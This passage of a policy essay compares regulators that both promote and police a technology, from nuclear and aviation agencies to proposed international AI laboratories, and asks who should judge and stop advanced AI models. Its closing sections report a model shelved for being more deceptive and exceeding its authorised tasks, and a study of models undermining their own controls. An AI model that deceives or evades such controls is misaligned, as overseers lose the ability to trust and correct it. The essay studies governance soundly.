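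Leasing and safety are a harder case for Carrigan, because the same division did both and worked closely with the industry. He attributes its leniency mainly to politicians. In the 1990s Congress reduced royalties to encourage deepwater drilling, before companies had the technology to do it safely. In 2006 it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Polls also showed public opinion shifting towards economic growth over environmental protection. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure, and Carrigan doubts it would have acted very differently.

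Carrigan concedes that separation might have helped officials resist political pressure. A joint mandate can also make that pressure more effective, since it's easier to push an agency towards drilling if leasing is already part of its job. He makes a good case that the joint mandate was not the main cause of the failure, but he doesn't show that it was harmless.

The 2011 split partly restored an arrangement that had already failed. Before 1982, one Interior bureau leased offshore land and another supervised the drilling. They duplicated some work and overlooked other work, so the department combined their offshore jobs in MMS. In July 2026 it merged leasing and safety again, this time in the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The department gives better coordination and less duplication as its reasons in *Transition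 to the Marine Minerals Administration*. NRDC, an environmental group, objects in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that an independent commission had recommended the separation after finding dangerous conflicts of interest.

Within a month of the merger, the new body proposed easing the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The merger may not be the cause, because this was the Trump administration's second attempt, as Anchondo (2026) points out in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, and the first came in 2020, when leasing and safety were still separate. In 2019 the separate safety bureau had also relaxed some of the well-control rules it adopted after Deepwater Horizon. Carrigan's doubts about the split look well founded so far.

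### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted the systems would work, and that managers had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing the following January, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

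The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and many of its habits, and four years of separation were not enough to change how people worked. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the agency concentrated too much on licensing new plants and too little on the safety of those already running.

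The NRC could still be lenient a generation later. In late 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, in Ohio, postpone an inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of its vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the agency's decision to allow the delay. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so capture by the industry is a better explanation than conflicting mandates.

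Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that the NRC is far too cautious because it takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for clean electricity. Its rules did make reactors more expensive after 1979, but orders for new ones had already collapsed because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Fifty years after the split, politicians were asking the NRC to give more weight to promotion. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

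### The aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

In 1996 Congress changed the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without splitting it. A ValuJet airliner had crashed in Florida that May, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA's duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed much of the promotional language and made safety the highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions, and mainly wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict. Some promotional language also stayed in the law, including a clause quoted by Biber, still in force in 2000, that told the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

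Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

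The FAA relied on Boeing partly because it had too few experts of its own. Deleting a promotional duty does nothing about that.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots of the problem, told them how to respond, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came before the revision was ready. The FAA had expected the fix in time, but its decision fit the builder's threshold in the illustration better than that of a judge who counts the whole loss.

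The 1996 change may still have helped. American airlines had far fewer fatal crashes in the following decades, but flying also became safer in countries that made no such change.

### Japan after 2012

Japan came closer to fully separating the two jobs. In September 2012 it replaced NISA, the regulator whose independence IAEA reviewers had accepted five years earlier, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Parliament must approve the new body's five commissioners, and it belongs to the environment ministry instead of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. It wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and every reactor had to meet them before restarting. The first reactor restarted in August 2015.

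The authority has been willing to make expensive decisions. From 2021 to 2023 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of poor security. In November 2024 it made its first refusal under the new rules when it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

The separation has not been complete, though. In 2022 officials from the authority met privately with the industry ministry's energy agency to discuss letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The commissioners had not yet considered the question in public. In February 2023 they approved new rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one, although they normally decide by consensus. The government then let the industry ministry decide how long reactors may operate, while the authority kept the power to judge whether they were safe.

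Japan is the most encouraging of these cases, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new structure. After Fukushima, much of the public distrusted nuclear power, and judges ordered several reactors to stay shut. Even NISA would probably have become stricter in those conditions. Governments tend to reform a regulator just after a disaster, when everyone is paying more attention to safety, so comparing before and after usually overstates the reform's effect. The new authority also got tougher rules and used its power to refuse, while Congress gave the FAA nothing comparable in 1996.

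### Does the duty to separate regulators apply to the IAEA?

Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety legally requires each party with nuclear power plants to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The reasoning is that a regulator must be free to refuse or withdraw a licence, and its judgement is less trustworthy if it also has to make nuclear power succeed.

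The article requires a separation of "functions" but does not require the bodies to belong to different ministries. Japan was already a party when it put NISA in the industry ministry in 2001. Other countries could question this at the convention's review meetings, but they could not make Japan change it.

Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety does not bind the IAEA. Only states and certain regional organisations, such as Euratom, can join the convention, and it defines a regulator as a body with legal authority to license nuclear plants, which the IAEA lacks. But the IAEA, which has a dual mandate itself, provides the secretariat for meetings of a convention that requires countries to keep promotion and regulation apart.

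The reasoning behind the article applies only partly to the IAEA. A national regulator that is too lenient can license a dangerous plant, but after a lenient IAEA review the national regulator still has to decide. That is a fair reason to hold the agency to a looser rule. The reason is much weaker when a country is building its first reactor and its regulator has little experience, or when a bank relies on an IAEA review before making a loan, because the agency's opinion then partly takes the place of a licence.

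The convention does not cover weapons inspections. The case for separation is clearest for judging harm to health, work that UNSCEAR and the WHO could lead without a new agency.

Splitting the IAEA would leave the same governments in charge of both halves. If some wanted gentle safety reviews, they could appoint a compliant director to the new safety agency or underfund it. But its director would no longer have to explain to them why a harsh review had delayed a reactor that the same organisation was helping to build.

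## Which AI bodies and proposals combine building with judging?

Most detailed proposals for international AI bodies would have one organisation build advanced systems and another judge whether they are safe. The clearest exception is a plan for a single laboratory that alone would develop advanced AI worldwide and would decide for itself when to stop. Existing public bodies don't build leading models, but some must both encourage the use of AI and find fault with it, much as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

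A laboratory that trained a powerful model and then ruled on its safety would combine building and judging more fully than the IAEA, which mostly judges reactors that others build. Who can stop a release also matters, because a body that finds a model dangerous may have no power to keep it off the market.

### One laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. Member states would outlaw training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations everywhere except at MAGIC. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, took about 20 times as many operations, according to the figure in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

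Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to check a model for dangers once it is finished, because its abilities may improve rapidly during training. Inspectors must watch the whole process and be able to abort it, which they believe requires a single, tightly controlled facility. They also expect a monopoly to remove the pressure to hurry. Safer designs may be less capable at first, and companies competing for customers would have reason to abandon them.

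MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. It would build stronger ones only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop building until there was new evidence. The rule is strict, but the laboratory would apply it to itself. The first products would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new cancer treatments, and someone would have to verify that they posed no safety risk before release. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would do this. They mention a monitoring agency that would make sure the laboratory used the best safety techniques, and think an auditing body like the IAEA could complement MAGIC, but don't describe the powers of either.

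An outside auditor might struggle to learn much about MAGIC's work. Staff would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, under confidentiality agreements backed by the threat of prison. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a thief could do great damage with a stolen model, but it would also stop a worried engineer from talking to anyone outside. Member states would have a financial reason to want a release, because they would share the economic gains once MAGIC's systems were in use.

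The paper is a short outline that deliberately leaves out detailed rules. An outside judge may not have been chosen yet, so the paper is weak evidence that the laboratory was meant to judge itself.

In that version, member states would do the policing by ordering cloud computing companies to block large training runs and checking one another's enforcement. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) gives part of this job to MAGIC itself, which would do the research while also "preventing other actors from illegally developing advanced AI". That is closer to the atomic authority proposed in 1946, whose engineers would have built the dangerous plants and looked for secret ones.

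MAGIC's rule also depends on what counts as proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They describe two responses. Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce positive evidence of safety. The researcher Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and suggests convincing tests such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. If the evidence is unclear, Miotti and Wasil's rule keeps the model in the laboratory, while Righetti's lets it go ahead. A lenient or inattentive judge therefore does more harm under Righetti's rule, because the model goes ahead unless the judge objects.

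### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Advanced AI is becoming similarly expensive. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

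The name covers several plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, so that AI is designed safely and in the global interest. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a project that several governments would sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee, with particular attention to a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is for countries other than the United States and China. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, and these countries could "call home" some of them. Others use the name for a laboratory that would do only safety research.

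In the projects that build AGI, the sponsoring governments would be both investors and overseers. A government that has spent billions on a model will be under pressure to show taxpayers something for it, even if it wants the model to be safe.

CERN shares oversight of its radiation safety with French and Swiss authorities under a 2010 agreement, because its site lies in both countries. It has no authority over anyone else's accelerators. An AI laboratory that closely copied CERN would therefore build under the oversight of outside safety authorities and have no power to police its rivals.

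Belfield rejects the comparison with CERN for another reason. Rival countries can share CERN's work because it has little military use, whereas advanced AI could be a vital strategic asset. He thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, proposed a public laboratory, Sentinel, that would judge other developers. According to *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, Sentinel would have loosely resembled a CERN for AI and aimed to become the "brain" of an international regulator. The institute feared that Britain might have no meaningful influence over AI safety without such a laboratory. This is the 1946 argument that inspectors need builders' knowledge, applied to a country that wanted influence. Britain chose a more limited body, the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models but does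 not build leading models of its own.

### An IAEA for AI

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's dual mandate. He quotes the objectives in the IAEA's Statute and adapts them to AI. The agency would enlarge AI's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed the most advanced AI unsafely or insecurely. It would write standards, inspect large computing centres, and promote research and wider access to AI. The promotional work could include training people and helping countries build computing infrastructure.

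Belfield thinks the two duties support each other. Countries would be more willing to let AI development continue if they knew others were following the same rules, and the offer of access would give them a reason to join. He also considers the IAEA a success at both promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations.

He would strengthen the incentive with a separate treaty on the specialised chips used to train AI. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Chips would give the AI agency much more leverage than the IAEA gets from its technical help, because every leading developer needs them and they go out of date within a few years. But the agency's findings would then determine who could take part in a very valuable industry, so governments would have more reason to lobby the agency.

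Belfield's comparison blurs the IAEA's distinction between safeguards and reactor safety. His agency would apply one set of monitored standards to AI theft, misuse and accidents, so it would have more authority over safety than the IAEA has. Its dual mandate would also extend to binding judgements about safety, on which the IAEA's record offers little guidance.

The agency would not build the models. Companies would do that at first, and Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and leading companies could later combine their efforts in one project. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter aircraft, for which allies shared the cost and received work and access according to what they paid. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

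Belfield ranks this joint project against a private one and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. He expects it to be safer because several governments would share the decisions, and because there would be less of a race if all the largest training runs took place in one project. These rankings are his own judgement, and he notes that experts have not reached a consensus.

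Belfield would let national regulators refuse to authorise a risky domestic model after independent tests. If the same rule applied to the joint project, an American regulator would have to be willing to stop a project led by its own government. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position before 1974, except that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power itself.

### Laboratories with separate inspectors

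In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues list eight jobs that international bodies might do and divide them among four model institutions. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and give more countries access to them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the scientific evidence on benefits and risks, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research on making systems safer.

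Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent for two of these institutions. They compare its regulatory work to the Governance Organization and its bank of reactor fuel to the Collaborative, so they split jobs that the IAEA does together between separate bodies. They say they grouped the jobs this way because doing one job in a group helps with the others, and because similar organisations already exist. They do not claim that the division resolves conflicts between mandates or that their grouping is the best one.

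They also say some of the bodies could merge. The Commission and the Safety Project are an "obvious pairing", and the Collaborative could become a leading centre for safety research. Their section on mergers does not suggest combining the Collaborative with the Governance Organization. However, access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries that accept the Governance Organization's rules, much as the NPT links peaceful nuclear help to inspection.

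Ho and colleagues give a good argument against separating safety research from development. Researchers may understand a system better if they work beside the people building it, and an outside project could draw safety experts away from the companies that need them. Companies might also refuse to share models that are valuable and easy to copy. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew these problems firsthand, though their employers also had an interest in keeping the work in-house. Their argument is about research and does not require the builders to have the final say on a release.

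Their Commission would do for AI roughly what UNSCEAR does for radiation. They want a clear buffer between its experts and governments, and advice that informs policy without prescribing it. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI along these lines in August 2025. The panel assesses opportunities as well as risks, but it has no duty to promote the spread of AI.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that separates building from judging more explicitly and sets different rules for four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk until there were adequate safety measures. One agency would set standards and monitor compliance,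 while the laboratory would do research. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and another body would settle disputes.

Scholefield and colleagues compare this treaty with MAGIC and with a draft by Tolga Bilge. Under Bilge's draft, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵, just over what GPT-4 used. A fixed ceiling would stop the laboratory from approving ever larger models for itself, provided someone else could detect a breach. However, the ceiling limits only computing power, so a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below it.

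In Scholefield and colleagues' own plan, developers would continue to build AI, with no international laboratory. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the developers' models, security and management, and would have the authority to pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Bilge and two other colleagues. *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, for 20 years. It divides the jobs that MAGIC would have combined. A laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would do the joint research, an International AI Safety Commission would make and enforce the rules, and there would also be a tribunal. The plan is meant to create international controls that can survive rivalry between countries. A separate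 commission should help, because countries would have less reason to suspect it of protecting its own research.

Two reader responses to *A Narrow Path* show how incentives could still undermine its plan. One reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, which would give the laboratory a commercial reason to release more. A reader also asked whether a developer or cloud company would be slow to use an emergency "kill switch", because a shutdown would cost it money. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns, which would make the regulator answer for excessive caution as well as for accidents.

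| Plan | Who builds the most advanced AI | Who judges it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | Mainly the laboratory; nobody named to verify its products | The laboratory |
| Ho and colleagues | Companies, and perhaps the Collaborative | The Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | Left open |
| Belfield | Companies, then perhaps a joint project of the US and its allies | National safety institutes and an international agency | National regulators |
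| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A joint laboratory, for very high-risk AI | A separate agency | A treaty ban on extreme risks; a council makes the main political decisions |
| *A Narrow Path* | GUARD | A separate safety commission | The commission |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers | National safety institutes | The institutes |

Some plans fall between these designs. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would be one of three agencies inside a new intergovernmental organisation. The organisation would both build AI and ban unsafe AI, much as the IAEA has separate departments under one leadership. The laboratory would also pay dividends to the organisation's member states and their citizens.

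*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure sites under one international organisation. The organisation would coordinate and monitor development there and could cut off access. Member states could also monitor the sites and halt dangerous work, through a collective off-switch or, in extreme cases, by acting alone. The purpose is to stop the organisation or anyone else from gaining tyrannical power. The plan leaves the organisation with conflicting mandates and relies on the states to correct for this. But a state could also halt work for reasons unrelated to safety.

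### Public bodies with both duties

The European Commission created the EU AI Office within its technology department in January 2024. The founding decision requires the office to investigate possible breaches of the EU's AI Act and develop ways to test general-purpose models. The office must also help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. It has separate units for safety, regulation and innovation, all under one director.

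The AI Office has much stronger powers than an IAEA safety team. From 2 August 2026 the AI Act lets the Commission fine the developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. These outside checks are useful, but the Commission still decides whether to act.

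The Commission is also helping to pay for very large computing centres where European companies and scientists can train advanced models. When it announced the scheme in February 2025, it compared the partnership to a CERN for AI. If one of these centres produces a powerful European model, the Commission will have to judge a system that its own programme helped to create. The AI Act avoids this problem for AI systems that EU institutions use themselves by having the European Data Protection Supervisor oversee them.

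The US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Under its founding statement, CAISI must test AI for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. It must also defend American companies against foreign rules it considers burdensome and help the United States dominate international AI standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a way to free innovators from excessive regulation. CAISI cannot itself forbid a release, although the Commerce Department controls exports.

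CAISI's tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, show why this combination invites suspicion. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than the American models it tested them against. Lutnick welcomed the results as proof that American AI was dominant. The tests may well have been accurate, and other laboratories could repeat many of them because DeepSeek's models were free to download. But people in other countries had a reason to discount the findings, much as China did with the IAEA's report on Fukushima's water. How CAISI reports a serious fault in an American model would be more informative, because its duties conflict there.

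China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China wanted it to encourage cooperation on AI, spread the benefits to developing countries and coordinate rules and technical standards. The proposal resembled the IAEA's promotional and standard-setting work, but it included no inspectors, no laboratory to build advanced models and no power to stop their release. Such an organisation could still face a conflict when writing safety standards, because strict ones might slow the spread of the technology it was promoting.

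## Would a joint AI laboratory have the same conflict, and what would limit it?

A joint AI laboratory that judged its own models would probably have a worse conflict of mandates than the IAEA. The IAEA promotes reactors that other people build and license, so it loses some goodwill when it gives one a harsh safety review. A laboratory that rejected its own model would be holding up years of its own work. Governments could reduce the conflict by having a separate body evaluate the models. But that body would need staff, computing power and full access to the models, and the same governments would probably control both it and the laboratory.

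### Judging your own product

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a closer match for a joint AI laboratory than the IAEA is, because it developed reactors in its own laboratories and also licensed those that companies built.

| | IAEA | US Atomic Energy Commission | AI laboratory with a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the technology | Countries and companies | The commission and companies | The laboratory |
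| Who decides whether it is safe to use | National regulators, sometimes with IAEA advice | The commission | The laboratory, unless a treaty names someone else |
| What a harsh verdict costs the judge | Friction with a government it is helping | Delay to a technology it developed | Delay to its own product |
| Who else can check | Regulators, other reactor builders, UNSCEAR | Outside scientists and the commission's own dissenters | Very few people |

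In 1964 the commission asked scientists at Brookhaven, one of its own laboratories, to update an estimate of how many people the worst reactor accident could kill. The new figures were much higher than those it had published in 1957, and it withheld them until 1973. The IAEA can seldom withhold findings in this way, because the reactors and most of the data belong to governments. A joint AI laboratory could, because it would own the model, the test results and the computers needed to repeat the tests.

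If the laboratory had a monopoly, outsiders would also have nothing to compare it with. The IAEA's advisers had this problem in 1986, when they relied on Soviet experts who did not mention the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. A sole laboratory would employ most of the people able to spot such an omission. Scientists elsewhere would fall behind because the law would stop them from training large models. Anyone who wanted to work on advanced AI would have only one possible employer, and so would have a reason to avoid offending it.

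The conflict would affect some of the laboratory's oversight more than the rest. Some plans would have it search for secret AI projects, which resembles the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. It would have a strong reason to do that well, since a secret rival would threaten its monopoly, and it might even treat a harmless university project as a violation. Deciding whether its own model is safe to release is more like judging reactor safety, and the laboratory would gain from a lenient decision. Measuring the harm a model did after release, such as fraud, would be like estimating how many cancers Chernobyl caused, because the harm might be spread thinly over millions of people. The laboratory would also hold most of the records needed to find it.

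A joint laboratory would have some advantages over a company. It would have no competitors to beat and, in most plans, no shareholders. Its member states would also suffer much of the harm from an accident. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a builder that bore a fifth of the loss would go ahead at any risk below 5%, but one that bore four-fifths would do so only below 1.25%, close to the 1% that is best for everyone. The larger share makes the laboratory more cautious only if officials treat harm to their citizens as their own loss, and a minister who has to justify the laboratory's budget next year may not do so.

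The laboratory's judges would also know the systems well. People who watched a model during training know which problems appeared and what their colleagues did about them, while an outsider who sees only the finished model has to guess at both.

### Are nuclear analogies any use for AI?

Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the whole comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argue that nuclear weapons need special materials, such as plutonium, and that inspectors can find tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with widespread uses, so they think inspections like the IAEA's would fail. They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

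One reasonable objection to a monopoly is that inspectors might not find secret projects, which would leave the laboratory with hidden rivals and a reason to hurry. But training the largest models still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, several of which would have inspectors track the chips instead of the software. Unlike nuclear material, however, a trained model can be copied, and a thief would not need the chips that produced it.

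The objection matters much less in deciding who should judge a model. A builder has a stake in the verdict whether it makes reactors or software, and the drug regulator that Afina and Lewis prefer doesn't make drugs.

Hatz lists other differences between the two fields, including the speed of AI development, the dominance of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks. Hatz nevertheless finds that researchers get some value from nuclear history without assuming the technologies are alike. They learn from policies that failed, and they find ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Nuclear history is much less useful for prediction because it is a single case. The IAEA's record can suggest how a laboratory's judgement might go wrong, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

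One warning in the works Hatz reviewed is about secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can badly damage an organisation's deliberations, and Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security anyway. A joint laboratory that limited what its staff could share with each other could therefore make it harder for them to notice and discuss a danger, and still lose its secrets.

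### Could the laboratory keep saying no?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a joint laboratory could restrain itself, even if its rules allowed it to stop. In an online supplement to the book, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they imagine a director who must refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while scientists promise a cure for cancer. They worry that the position would go to someone who thinks the job includes approving research.

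Yudkowsky and Soares also think repeated failures create pressure to go ahead. Chernobyl's operators had attempted their turbine test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the fatal attempt in 1986. They say the operators expected to be fired if they did not run it. NASA postponed the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger several times before launching it in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. If an AI safety test failed three times, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the people in charge to proceed on the fourth attempt because another delay would be embarrassing.

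Two disasters are too few to show that people give in after three delays. NASA has also postponed launches many times and then flown safely, but those launches are rarely discussed. Still, delays do create pressure to go ahead, and a laboratory with thousands of staff and impatient governments would certainly face it.

Repeating a test is risky even if nobody is embarrassed. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in ten, and after each failure the builders make changes that don't fix the problem. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, after four attempts and 65% after ten. A rule that every model must pass a safety test is therefore weak unless it limits the number of attempts or requires new tests the builders haven't seen.

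Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, so even a well-run laboratory would fail, just as alchemists would have failed to make gold however well they cooperated. If this objection is correct, an honest evaluator would refuse one model after another and would need enough authority to keep doing so.

A joint laboratory could also run out of time. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, suggests that it might have 10, 30 or 50 years for its research, depending partly on tension between the great powers. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect. A laboratory that refused to release anything for a decade could lose a member in the same way, and its director would know that. The laboratory would face less commercial pressure than a company but more political pressure of this kind.

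### What happens when companies judge themselves

AI companies already build models, test them and decide whether to release them. In 2026 one company made its progress sound safer than its figures justified, and another held back a model that failed its tests.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and publishes reports on the risks they pose. Its safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

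In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and considered this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

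METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was true of a figure of 1.97, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told them more. Honest people can write a statement like Anthropic's, so a conflict of mandates is hard to prove from a single report.

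An earlier disagreement arose in May 2026, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR could not have found this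 difference if Anthropic had been the only developer.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had just told prospective investors that it might "imminently" do so. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. Companies that sell shares have a reason to be candid, because they can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. A joint laboratory would lack that reason.

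Anthropic's reports are more than public relations, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz began as a sceptic but came to think the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He adds that this is reassuring only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a builder can reject its own product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after it fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

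OpenAI made this decision with competitors close behind, so companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But a company that releases a deceptive model may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a monopoly does not face. OpenAI also had other models in development and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A joint laboratory might have only one large model, with several governments waiting for it. Outsiders also cannot tell from one refusal how many doubtful models a company has approved.

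### The terms for outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR placed six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

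Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier and much worse terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

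| Assessment | Staff and time | What the assessors can see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, published October 2026 | A fairly light review by three people | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it, or redact any part |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, published November 2026 | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Extensive internal data, and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information, but METR may reveal that it did |
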